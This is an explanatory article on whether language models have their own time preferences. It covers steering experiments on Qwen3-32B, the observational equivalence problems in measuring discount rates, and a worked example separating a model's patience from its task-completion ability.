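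Mráz and Shenk averaged Qwen3-32B's internal activity over long-term answers to general questions, subtracted the average for short-term answers, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activity while it gave advice about money. Before the model recommended waiting, the later sum had to be 8.3 times the immediate one at the strongest short-term setting, but only 1.1 times at the strongest long-term setting. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. Something inside the model therefore affects a range of choices between sooner and later, as one would expect of a preference. Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference may also capture related qualities, such as urgency or abstraction.

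### The case that they do not

Suppose a language model has no time preference of its own. When asked to choose between sums of money at different dates, it names the option with the higher present value at an assumed interest rate of 5%. Its answers would stay consistent across changes in wording, order and language, and an analyst would estimate a discount rate of 5%. But this would only be the interest rate the model assumed. Another model might answer by predicting what a typical person would say, and the estimate would then be the typical person's discount rate.

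Both models are observationally equivalent to one with its own time preference, so more questions of the same kind cannot distinguish either from such a model. Consistent answers don't establish a time preference either, since a calculator is more consistent than any person and has none. Mráz and Shenk's intervention would presumably also work on a model that only predicts what a patient or impatient adviser would say.

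A choice that affects what the model does next could separate them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to this than the questionnaires, because it had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The original identification problem remains, however, because a preference for the short version could come from a low flow payoff for tedious work or from a low discount factor.

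The case against seems stronger for now, at least for discounting. The wording tests in *Utility Engineering* did not include the discounting questions. In their answers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 do show a stable tendency to favour large later sums, which matters to anyone who asks them for financial advice. But none of this evidence connects a model's answers about delayed money with how it trades off sooner and later results while doing a long task.

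### Patience and the length of a task

Researchers sometimes describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. This measures ability, and it is easy to confuse with patience because both affect whether a model takes on long work. Suppose a model can have a payoff of 1 now or start a 40-step project that pays R at the end. It completes each step with probability p, one failure ends the project, and β is its discount factor per step. The project is worth

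(βp)^40 × R

The choice depends only on the product βp, so a capable, impatient model and a weak, patient one can make the same decision:

| | Capable and impatient | Weak and patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing each step (p) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Discount factor per step (β) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Smallest R for which it starts the project | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Share of projects completed if it must do them | 67% | 13% |
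| Smallest R if payment comes 20 steps after completion | 32.4 | 14.2 |

An auditor who saw only which projects the models accepted could not tell them apart. Completion rates identify p but not β. Delaying the payment identifies β because it changes the date of the reward without changing the work. The calculation assumes that each model knows its own success rate. An overconfident model would accept more long projects and look more patient than it is.

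Published results include mismatches of both kinds. GPT-4 was among the most capable models of 2023 and gave very impatient answers. An older version of Qwen3-4B gave extremely patient answers when no deadline applied, taking the later sum 99% of the time. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues required the outcome to arrive within one to five years, only the six-month option could meet the deadline, and the model chose it just 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose it. Some Claude models seem to have managed this by taking the sooner option for any deadline under ten years, a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

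Mráz and Shenk also tested whether making Qwen3-32B's answers more patient made it better at planning. They gave it 180 requests for travel itineraries and counted how many common-sense checks the plans passed. A moderate push towards the long term improved the plans, and a push towards the short term made them worse. The strongest push towards the long term produced the most patient financial advice but also made the itineraries worse.
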